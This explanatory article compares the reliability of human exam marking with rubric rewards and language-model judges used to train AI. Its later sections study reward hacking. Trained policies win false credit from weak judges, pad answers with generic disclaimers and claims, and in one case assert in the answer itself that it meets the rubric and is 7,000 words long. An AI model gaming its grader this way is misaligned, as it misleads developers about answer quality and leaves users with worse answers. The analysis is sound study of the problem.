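Allowing for the extra skills raised the share of candidates placed in the right grade, but by less than five percentage points in every case. In English literature, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 65.6% on the 2010 test, and in physics it rose from 76.7% to 77.1%. Wang and colleagues point out that even a small gain matters in a large exam. If 300,000 people took English literature, almost 14,000 more would get the right grade.

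The simulated tests had 55 multiple-choice questions and only three written ones, which made it hard to measure a written skill accurately. The researchers expect a larger gain with more written questions. But the simulation assumed that the extra skills existed, which favoured the method that allowed for them.

None of the ten tests was in mathematics. The physics result suggests that students' ability to get right answers is closely correlated with their ability to write good solutions in subjects of this kind. But students usually learn both skills from the same lessons, and most expect an examiner to read their working. A policy rewarded only for final answers has no such incentive to write good solutions. The shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found suggest that language models can get right answers without sound reasoning, even on mathematics and science problems.

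### How many points each criterion should get

Examiners who give partial credit usually add up fixed marks, and many AI rubrics do the same. Masters's model supports this because, under it, the total contains all the information about ability in a set of scores, so it doesn't matter which questions the marks came from.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that giving each criterion a fixed number of points wastes information when developers train models with rubrics. They treat each criterion as an exam question with its own difficulty and slope, and use the quality of a response in place of a candidate's ability. A neural network predicts the difficulty and slope from the text of the task and the criterion, and keeps adjusting as the model being trained changes. The reward is the estimate of quality that best fits the criteria the response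 passed and failed, combined with a starting assumption that most responses are near average.

Two responses with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards. This method produced 2% to 58% fewer ties than adding up points, depending on the dataset and policy. Ties matter because the policy cannot learn to prefer one solution over another if both get the same reward.

Yazdani and colleagues prove that if two criteria differ in difficulty or slope, no fixed points can extract the most information at every level of quality. The best number of points for a criterion is proportional to

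aφ(u) / [P(1 − P)], with u = a(z − b).

Here z is the quality of the response, and a and b are the slope and difficulty of the criterion. P is the chance that the response passes, and φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u.

A rubric with fixed points allows only one ratio of points between two criteria, but the best ratio depends on the quality of the response. Suppose both criteria have a slope of 1, and their difficulties are −1 and 1. For a response of quality 0, the two criteria should get equal points. For a response of quality 1, the easy criterion should get about 1.5 times as many points as the hard one, because a good response rarely fails an easy criterion, so a failure is strong evidence against it. For a response of quality −1, the hard criterion should get about 1.5 times as many, because a poor response rarely passes it.

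This result depends on the shape of the curve that relates quality to the chance of passing. The researchers use the normal curve. If the curve is logistic instead, as in the Rasch model, their proof shows that fixed points are best at every level of quality, provided each criterion's points are proportional to its slope. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so telling which is right would take a lot of data.

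The choice of curve matters most for surprising results, such as a good response failing an easy criterion. Under the normal curve, the effect on the reward can grow without limit as results become more surprising, while the logistic curve caps it. A judge that wrongly fails a good response on an easy criterion could therefore distort the reward more with the researchers' method than with fixed points.

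The independence assumption is also only partly true. In the researchers' data, the estimated quality of responses explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between verdicts on different criteria. Much of the rest came from similarly worded criteria, which can make a rubric count the same thing twice, just as a mark scheme can count a follow-on error twice.

The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Averaged over four datasets, the model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more of the rubric criteria when trained with the IRT reward than with ordinary points. On many of the harder criteria in medicine and science, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.6 percentage points. Its responses were also shorter, so the gains did not come from writing more.

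But the method made almost no difference with two other models. The score fell by 0.2 points with a smaller version of Qwen3.5 and rose by 0.1 with Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers also trained each model only once with each method. Training the same model twice with the same reward can produce different scores because of random sampling, so one run can't show whether a 1.7-point gain would repeat. The published confidence intervals don't account for this, because they reflect only the variation between groups of test questions.

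Differences in slope seemed to matter little in another test, in which Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. Given one pass and one fail, their model gave the pass a higher chance of passing 79.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a version that gave every criterion the same slope and 69.3% for averaging the other verdicts. Most of the improvement over averaging seems to come from estimating how difficult each criterion is.

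## Do graders agree about steps?

Random marking errors can cancel the advantage of partial credit, so it matters how often markers agree. Examiners have little room to disagree when they compare a final answer with a key, but much more when they decide whether a line of working deserves a mark. The same is true of the language models that judge solutions in training.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two markers give the same mark. It can look high simply because one mark is much more common than the others. Suppose two markers check the same 100 steps, each calls 90 of them right, and they agree on 88.

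| | Second marker: right | Second marker: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First marker: right | 84 | 6 |
| First marker: wrong | 6 | 4 |

If each marker had chosen 90 steps at random to call right, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

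A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The low value here points to a real problem, because the markers agreed on only four of the 16 steps that either called wrong. If each marker had called 50 steps right and they had still agreed on 88, kappa would be 0.76. Comparing kappas between sets of solutions with different error rates is therefore risky.

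On a question worth several marks, ordinary kappa treats a one-mark difference the same as a four-mark difference. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the differences, so larger ones count more. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the average squared difference between the two markers' marks for the same script, and E is what that average would be if the second marker's marks were shuffled randomly among the scripts.

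Suppose an examiner gives the four rectangle scripts 4, 2, 1 and 0 marks. A lenient colleague gives the script with the sign slip an extra mark for follow-through, for marks of 4, 3, 1 and 0. A severe colleague takes one mark off every script that scored above 0, for marks of 3, 1, 0 and 0.

| Agreement with the examiner | Lenient colleague | Severe colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark | 75% | 25% |
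| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Correlation | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The correlation is slightly higher for the severe colleague, even though that colleague and the examiner give the same mark only to the script that scored zero. Correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, so taking the same amount off every mark doesn't change it.

### Errors that averaging removes

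Severity is a marker's tendency to give lower marks than the work deserves. Halo is the influence of an overall impression on marks that should be separate, as when a neat solution earns a method mark for a method it doesn't contain. Drift is a change in a marker's standard over time. *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation* (Song, LeBeau and Lee, 2021) adds centrality, a habit of giving marks near the middle of the scale, and random inconsistency. In the paper's simulations, such errors made estimates of ability much less accurate, and having two people mark each answer restored some of the lost accuracy.

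How much extra markers help depends on whether they make the same errors. If every marker has a shared bias b, and their individual errors are independent with variance σ², the average of n markers has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If the shared bias is 2 marks and σ is 4, the typical error is about 4.5 marks with one marker and 2.8 with four. Adding more markers can't bring it below 2.

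Adding questions similarly lets random errors partly cancel, but a severe marker who marks the whole script takes marks off throughout. Exam boards can reduce this problem by sending a candidate's answers to different markers.

### One geometry paper

In 1913 Daniel Starch and E. C. Elliott reported the marks that many teachers gave the same geometry paper. *The Present Status of Written Examinations and Suggestions for Their Improvement* (Monroe and Souders, 1923) says that 116 teachers gave it marks from 28 to 92 out of 100. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of teachers as 138 and reports a probable error of 7.5, meaning that about half of the marks fell within 7.5 points of the average.

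The probable error of 7.5 points is more informative than the range, which depends on the two most extreme markers. If marks follow a normal curve with that probable error, the marks of about 130 markers will usually have a range of nearly 60 points. Still, half of the teachers gave marks more than 7.5 points from the average, in a subject where one might expect agreement. Marks for a single answer varied about as widely as marks for the whole paper.

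The teachers had no common mark scheme. Even allowing for that, *On the Reliability of Examination Markings*, a reader's letter in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in 1922, called the spread of marks very unsatisfactory. Monroe and Souders were less alarmed, and argued that the useful question was how examinations compared with other ways of measuring achievement.

A study with one paper also can't show whether teachers would rank several papers in the same order. Brookhart and colleagues describe a 1930 study in which 25 teachers each marked 25 algebra papers. The median correlation between a teacher's marks and the average marks was 0.946. Teachers can therefore agree well about which algebra papers are better while disagreeing about how many marks they deserve.

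Teachers also disagreed with themselves. Thirty English teachers marked five compositions in 1925 and marked them again two months later. One composition in five changed from a pass to a fail or the reverse.

### Pre-marked scripts

Exam boards now check marking as it happens. Senior examiners choose some candidates' responses in advance and decide on a mark for each, the definitive mark. The marking system then mixes these responses, which may be single answers or whole scripts, into other examiners' work. They typically make up about 5% of it, and the examiners don't know which they are. Examiners whose marks are close enough to the definitive ones carry on. The board may give the others guidance, retrain them or stop them from marking. The candidate receives the definitive mark whatever mark the examiner gave.

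Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used the records of these checks in a 2018 study, *Marking consistency metrics*. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking events from 453 exam components, which are mostly single papers. About 198,000 of the events came from responses that two examiners had marked independently, and the rest came from pre-marked responses.

For each question, the researchers calculated the mean and variance of the difference between the examiner's mark and the definitive mark. They added these up across the questions in a qualification, assuming errors on different questions were independent. They then used the grade boundaries and a normal curve to estimate how likely a candidate was to get the definitive grade, which is the grade the senior examiners' marks would have produced.

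The probability of getting the definitive grade could be calculated for 86 whole qualifications. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. The probability of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 in every case.

These figures already benefit from averaging over questions. Suppose an exam paper has 20 questions worth four marks each, and the error on each question has a standard deviation of half a mark, or 12.5% of the marks available. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the whole paper is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 marks out of 80, which is only 2.8%. A developer who uses a step label on its own doesn't get this reduction in error.

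The probabilities also depend on how far apart the grade boundaries are. If a grade spans 10 marks and the marking error has a standard deviation of 5 marks, a candidate in the middle of the grade has a 68% chance of getting it. If the grade spans 20 marks, the chance is 95%. The gap between mathematics and English therefore reflects the design of the exams as well as the consistency of the marking.

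Two examiners can reasonably value an argument differently, but the boards' systems record only one definitive mark for each response. Rhead and colleagues expect the probabilities would be somewhat higher if other legitimate marks counted. The definitive mark may also be wrong when most examiners agree on a different one, and the boards keep no formal record of who decided it.

### The same scripts, marked by a whole team

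Pre-marked responses may be easier to mark than most, because a board has little use for a test case that its senior examiners can't agree how to mark. Another Ofqual study, *Marking consistency studies* by Holmes, Morin and colleagues, therefore used teams of up to eight examiners for 23 exam papers from 2016 and 2017. Everyone in a team marked the same 100 scripts, and the researchers compared their marks with those of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper.

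The table shows the standard deviation of the differences, as a percentage of the marks available, for papers that appeared in both studies.

| Subject | Same 100 scripts | Pre-marked responses |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE mathematics | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| GCSE biology | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| GCSE English language | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| A-level economics | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| GCSE English literature | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| AS English literature | 11.4% | 8.9% |
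| AS history | 14.8% | 11.2% |

The AS is a qualification that pupils usually take a year before the A level. The two methods ranked the papers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94, but disagreement was about a third larger when the scripts were not chosen for the purpose. Some of that increase may have come from unfamiliar software and lower stakes, since these marks didn't affect any candidate. But the researchers left out examiners whose marking the principal examiner rated problematic, which would have made agreement look better.

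Some teams' marks differed on average from their principal examiner's. On OCR's AS history paper, the other examiners gave higher marks than the principal examiner by an average of 11.2% of the total. Averaging their marks would not have removed that difference. It isn't clear who was right, and Holmes and colleagues note that the principal examiners' own standards may have drifted in the eight months since the live marking.

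### What makes markers agree

The size of questions explains part of the difference between subjects. Holmes and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the marking error on a question was generally proportional to the marks it carried. If this holds and the errors are independent, the total error on ten four-mark questions will be about a third of the error on one 40-mark question. This favours mathematics, where mark schemes award small, separate marks. However, mathematics questions also tend to have objectively right answers, so we can't tell from these studies how much agreement would improve if examiners divided up the marks for a history essay in the same way.

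Dividing a script's questions among several markers also helps a little. When Holmes and colleagues simulated this by taking each question's mark from a random team member, the standard deviation of whole-script marks fell by 10% on average, but by only 2% in mathematics.

A shared points scheme seems to make marking more consistent, even when the markers choose it themselves. In a 1924 study that Brookhart and colleagues describe, 55 education students marked the same arithmetic paper three times. They disagreed less after they had discussed the results and worked out how many points each problem should carry. The discussion itself, or practice with the same paper, may also explain the improvement, but ASCD's *Are Grades Reliable?* also lists the use of clear criteria as its first practical lesson from the early research.

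Using fewer grades also raises agreement, partly because it hides differences. In 1915 Starch reduced the average variation between teachers from 4.2 points to 2.8 by having them sort compositions into five categories with fixed proportions. A scale with only right and wrong would hide even more differences.

### Agreement on single steps

Two people can disagree a lot about steps even in school mathematics. Two annotators checked solutions with correct final answers from Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained model. Both found errors in 7.9% of these solutions, and at least one found errors in 31.7%, so they disagreed about 23.8%.

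Much of that agreement could be chance, because each annotator found fault with only 19.8% of the solutions on average. If both did so equally often, they would have agreed on about 68% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.25. For the model trained to imitate human working, agreement was 86.8% and kappa about 0.35. For each model, both annotators found a mistake in only about a quarter of the solutions that at least one of them faulted.

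These figures measure agreement on whether a solution contains a wrong step, not on where the first one is. Agreement on the location can't be higher and is probably lower, since two annotators who both find a mistake may point to different lines. Training a PRM to find the first wrong step requires labels of its location. Agreement may be higher on solutions with wrong answers, because the annotators then know there is a mistake to find.

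The disagreement leaves the true error rate very uncertain. If only the mistakes that both annotators reported were real, 7.9% of the first model's right answers had faulty working. But if every mistake that either reported was real, and each annotator missed mistakes independently, then each caught only about 40% of the mistakes and the true rate was about 50%.

Experts and models can also disagree about shortcuts. Ren and colleagues used a panel of judges that agreed with experts 75% of the time. Based on the published error rates, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45, which is only moderate agreement.

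### Language models as markers

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited model judges the way measurement researchers study human markers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 2,377 essays, at least three times each. The essays included 977 practice answers for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 essays in English. One model did not score the English essays because its provider had withdrawn access.

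The judges differed mainly in severity. On the ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human marks on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 below, a difference of 219 points. A developer who chose a judge by its correlation with the human marks would not have noticed this difference, because every judge's correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the average marks of two trained people differed by no more than 1% of the range of marks, while those of the most severe and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%. Part of that gap arises because there were eleven judges and only two people, but the judges' marks were still 8 to 15 times as spread out by a fairer measure.

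Changing a model's version had an effect like drift. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted severity by more than chance would explain. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, so developers could use a small set of essays as exam boards use pre-marked scripts.

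A first comparison suggested that the judges might show more halo than trained people, but a second, which used the same essays and criteria for both, found no credible excess. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate request roughly halved the halo in the models tested. A developer could do the same with a rubric, though this would take more requests.

Repeating a request makes a judge more consistent but barely improves its accuracy. Sunkavalli's estimates for the ENEM essays imply that a single score from one judge would typically differ by about 98 points from the average of a large panel of similar judges. Repeating the request indefinitely would reduce that difference only to 88 points, while averaging single scores from four judges would reduce it to 49. However, the average of the twelve judges was still 88 points below the human marks.

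A judge's severity matters less when training compares solutions to the same problem. DeepSeek's formula subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any severity that affects all the solutions equally. It does not cancel errors that differ between solutions, and the model being trained may learn to exploit those. Severity still matters when a solution has to reach a fixed score. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the human marks would have passed them. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%.

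### What happens when the answer key is removed

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found almost no difference between judges. Two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores. Differences in the judges' overall severity explained 0.2%, compared with 16.7% in Sunkavalli's audit.

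Lin removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions to see why the judges agreed so well. Agreement here means the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the judges.

| What the judges had | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

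Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less consistent and more generous, by 7.4% of full marks. It also made their reasoning effort matter more. Without the official answer, the judges could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but they did much worse where they needed it.

This result complicates the case for process reward. Judges with the official answer may agree mainly because they all check against the same key, even when the rubric covers working. Sunkavalli's judges had a rubric, but essays have no official answer, which may explain why the judges differed so much. The two studies used different models and tasks, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

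Lin's agreement figures can be low even when the judges differ no more than usual. On six questions whose sources published no rubric, the intraclass correlation was only 0.466, yet the judges' scores were about as close together as on the questions with detailed rubrics. The six sets of answers had received nearly the same marks, so there was little real variation to detect. Kappa falls for a similar reason when nearly every step is right.

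Unlike Lin, Sapkota and Murshed had human marks to compare with, for 28 scripts from a university exam in discrete mathematics (*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, 2026). Six models marked the exam's seven questions under two policies. The strict policy demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while the liberal one gave credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation.

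The liberal policy brought every model's marks closer to the human marks. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's average error per question fell from 2.29 points to 1.87, the lowest of any model. That is still large, because the human marks on a question covered a range of only about 4 to 10 points. Even the best models matched the human mark exactly only 22% of the time.

Getting closer to the human marks did not always improve the ranking of the candidates. When Gemini 3.1 Pro switched from the strict policy to the liberal one, its average error on the exam total fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 scripts, that drop could be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal policy after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, so the smaller errors don't show that it would suit another exam. The study doesn't report how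 closely two human markers would have agreed on these scripts, so it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

### When judges are wrong together

Developers often use several judges and accept the majority's verdict. Suppose each of three judges misjudges 20% of steps. If their errors are independent, the majority misjudges about 10%. If they always make the same errors, the majority still misjudges 20%. If they all misjudge the same 10% of steps and make independent errors on the rest, the majority misjudges about 13%, and adding more judges could not bring that below 10%.

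Language models may share errors because developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on the output of other models. They may all accept a familiar formula where it doesn't apply, or accept an unsound explanation because it is confident. In Sunkavalli's audit, all eleven model judges were harsher than the trained human graders on all four sets of English essays. On one set, the models' scores were lower by between 24% and 39% of the range of marks. Taking the median of the eleven would have left most of that gap.

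The judges also seem to agree with one another more than with people. Sunkavalli's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.72 between two judges' single scores for ENEM essays on the same topic, compared with 0.47 to 0.56 between the judges and the human marks. Noise in the human marks probably explains part of the gap. Two trained people marked each of the English essays. Across the four sets, their marks had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.77 with each other, while the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with a human marker's.

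To find errors that judges share, a developer needs solutions whose correct marks were established without relying on the judges' agreement. Lin included blank answer sheets, which always scored zero, and the official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks. Those are easy to mark, and a judge could get both right and still give full marks to the bare trial. A useful set of pre-marked solutions would also include right answers with bad working and wrong answers with mostly good working.

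## Can a response satisfy the rubric without being good?

Graders can agree closely and still reward the wrong thing. Good essays tend to be fluent and well organised, so a grader who looks only for those features will usually mark ordinary candidates correctly. But a candidate who writes a fluent, well-organised essay without a sound argument may get a higher mark than the essay deserves.

### Fooling an essay-scoring program

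ETS uses the e-rater program to help score essays in the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. The program measures features such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and weights them to predict the score a human marker would give. Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked writers to fool an early version in *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS studies, summarises the experiment.

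Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists, received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. They then wrote 63 essays in answer to GRE questions, some that they expected e-rater to score too high and others too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, also scored the essays from 1 to 6.

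Writers expected e-rater to score 30 essays too high, and it did so for 26, eight of them by at least two points. Only 10 of 24 attempts to make it score too low worked. The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. A variant reworded the first sentence, replaced a few key words and reordered the other sentences. According to the American teachers' organisation NCTE (2013), some essays that got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers used key phrases from the question but agreed with the argument instead of analysing it.

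The same researchers had also compared e-rater with human markers on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were not trying to fool it. The table shows how often two scores were within one point of each other.

| | Ordinary essays | Essays written to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| e-rater and a human reader | 93% | 65% |

The readers also agreed with each other less often about the second set, so those essays were probably harder to score. But e-rater's agreement with the readers fell much further, and nobody could have predicted that from the results on ordinary essays.

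A program can match human markers on ordinary essays while ignoring what the essays say. One of the later studies that Wendler and Bridgeman collected tested a version of e-rater without information about each topic's vocabulary. On one type of GRE question, its scores correlated at 0.79 with a human marker's, compared with 0.74 for a second human marker. This presumably works because candidates who write fluently also tend to argue well. The writers in the experiment deliberately wrote essays in which fluency and quality of argument didn't match.

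Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not score essays accurately as the only marker in an important exam. The GRE therefore used the program to check a human marker's score, and a second person read the essay if the two scores differed. A candidate who fooled e-rater would gain little unless the essay also fooled a person.

### Templates and teaching to the test

Candidates can tailor their writing to a scoring program without knowing how it works, by memorising sentences that fit almost any topic and adding the subject during the exam. Isaac Bejar and colleagues at ETS called such sentences shell text. For example, "The argument rests on several assumptions that the author has not supported" would suit most questions that ask for a critique. It is also good English, so a program that mainly measures form is unlikely to mark it down.

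Coaching may explain some differences between e-rater and human markers. *a few more e rater notes*, a post by the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, quotes Les Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, on GRE essays from mainland China. E-rater scored one type of these essays more than half a point higher on average than human markers did. Perelman writes that ETS researchers acknowledged coaching and gaming in discussing this gap. The gap alone wouldn't prove that coaching or gaming caused it, because the program and the markers may give different weight to correct grammar and good reasoning.

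Scores can also mislead when nobody is trying to trick the marker. The education researcher Daniel Koretz has studied score inflation, which occurs when test results improve more than pupils' knowledge of the subject. Teachers may spend more time on the topics and question types that usually come up and less on the rest. Researchers can check for inflation by comparing the gains with those on another test of the same subject that teachers had no reason to prepare for. If the gains are real, most of them should appear on the other test too.

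### When the judge gives credit by mistake

AI researchers use a similar check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge considered met. A panel of three stronger models then graded answers with the same rubrics, but their scores had no effect on training.

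This design separates judging errors from gaps in the rubric. If the panel rejects what the training judge credited, the judge has misapplied the rubric, and a better judge can solve the problem. If the panel also gives a poor answer a high score, the rubric is missing something that matters, and a better judge can't fix that.

The researchers compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge's matched on 92% in both.

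Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that every member of the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reject / weight of all new credits.

Suppose a policy gains credit for criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and every panel member rejects the 3-point criterion. The rate is 30%, or 3 of the 10 points, but it would be zero if even one member accepted that criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds.

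| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

These figures count only new credit, so they do not mean that 65% of all the credit was wrong. The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements while the judge keeps crediting some new criteria by mistake, since answers vary from one check to the next.

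The policy trained with the weak judge got slightly worse later in training. In medicine, the panel's average score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and kept nearly all of its gain.

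Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate in medicine also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort all 53,447 cases in which the panel rejected new credit. They found three main types, which the table illustrates with invented answers. The criterion in the table comes from one of the rubrics and requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, diluting the blood.

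| Mistake by the judge | Share of cases | Answer that might wrongly get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass," without mentioning dilution |
| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy," leaving the judge to supply the cause |
| Accepts a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | "The amount of blood increases in pregnancy" |

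The weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of mistakes. The researchers suggest that these mistakes reflect general weaknesses of grading with rubrics. That seems plausible, though language models sorted the mistakes and may have missed differences that a doctor or scientist would notice.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges need to see the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. As a control, the researchers deleted general statements and kept the required content, and the two judges upheld 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit.

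So deleting the content that earned the credit reduced GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 percentage points more than deleting the padding did. Some deletions may have left traces of the required content, but it's unlikely that most did. In one example, a patient asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differed between regions, but the judge gave it credit for asking.

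Lin's judges gave blank answer sheets zero, but a blank sheet is easier to catch than an answer missing its main point. Such an answer can still use the right vocabulary and sound careful.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge and the panel largely agreed about the medical answers of the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with that judge. With the rubrics, the three models on the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. But without the rubrics, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

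The judges without rubrics also rated several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding something, such as false or invented information, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

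For example, suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and no errors gets five points. A long answer with seven of the facts and five false statements gets seven. After the first false statement, further ones don't lower the score, so the policy has an incentive to keep adding claims that might match a criterion.

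The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the criteria that required including something tended to be longer (correlation 0.53). They contained more false claims because they made more claims, but the share that were false was no larger. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not test the cause by training a model with differently weighted rubrics.

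The policy answered without access to the rubrics, so it had most to gain from content that many of them rewarded. Advice to see a doctor, for example, fits almost any medical question, much as shell text fits almost any essay. The share of criteria that the policy's answers met rose by 35 percentage points for safety disclaimers and by 12.5 points for specific facts.

It's less certain that the trained policy was worse overall. The judges without rubrics were still instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to one that listed many items and got several wrong. Those instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they would have favoured the original model, and no doctors compared the two sets of answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Where both ways of judging produced a clear winner, the judges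 without rubrics preferred the original model on 57% of questions.

A stronger training judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality as scored by GPT-5.4 fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model can exploit a fixed rubric by learning one habit that always scores well. For example, a model that starts every answer with a tidy summary may earn marks for good organisation on every question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by leaving out some criteria at random at each training step. They left out the same criteria for all 16 answers to a question, so the scores remained comparable.

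GPT-4o-mini was the training judge again. To measure quality, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions from other datasets. The table gives Claude's scores for policies with 8 billion parameters.

| | Best score in training | Average for steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
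| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria raised scores later in training but barely changed the best score. The science policy's score still fell 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 when the researchers kept every criterion. Stopping at the peak with every criterion kept would have given 67.5%, about ten points above the later average with criteria dropped.

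To do that, a developer has to know when the peak has passed, and the training score doesn't show it. The stronger judge does, but it cost 20 times as much per token. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubrics require, the two probabilities get closer. When they stop getting closer, training may have stopped helping. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

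Dropping more criteria doesn't always help. In medicine, dropping 60% of them gave a later average half a point lower than keeping them all did, perhaps because too few remained to cover the important qualities. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did even worse, at 27.0%. The researchers trained only one policy for each setting, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

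Repeated criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the results further. But no form of dropout can penalise a fault that isn't in the rubric.

### Asking for evidence

Some models learn to add claims for the judge that their answer is good. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it further with rubric rewards. One of its answers, which was supposed to derive a formula in statistical physics, included claims that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks.

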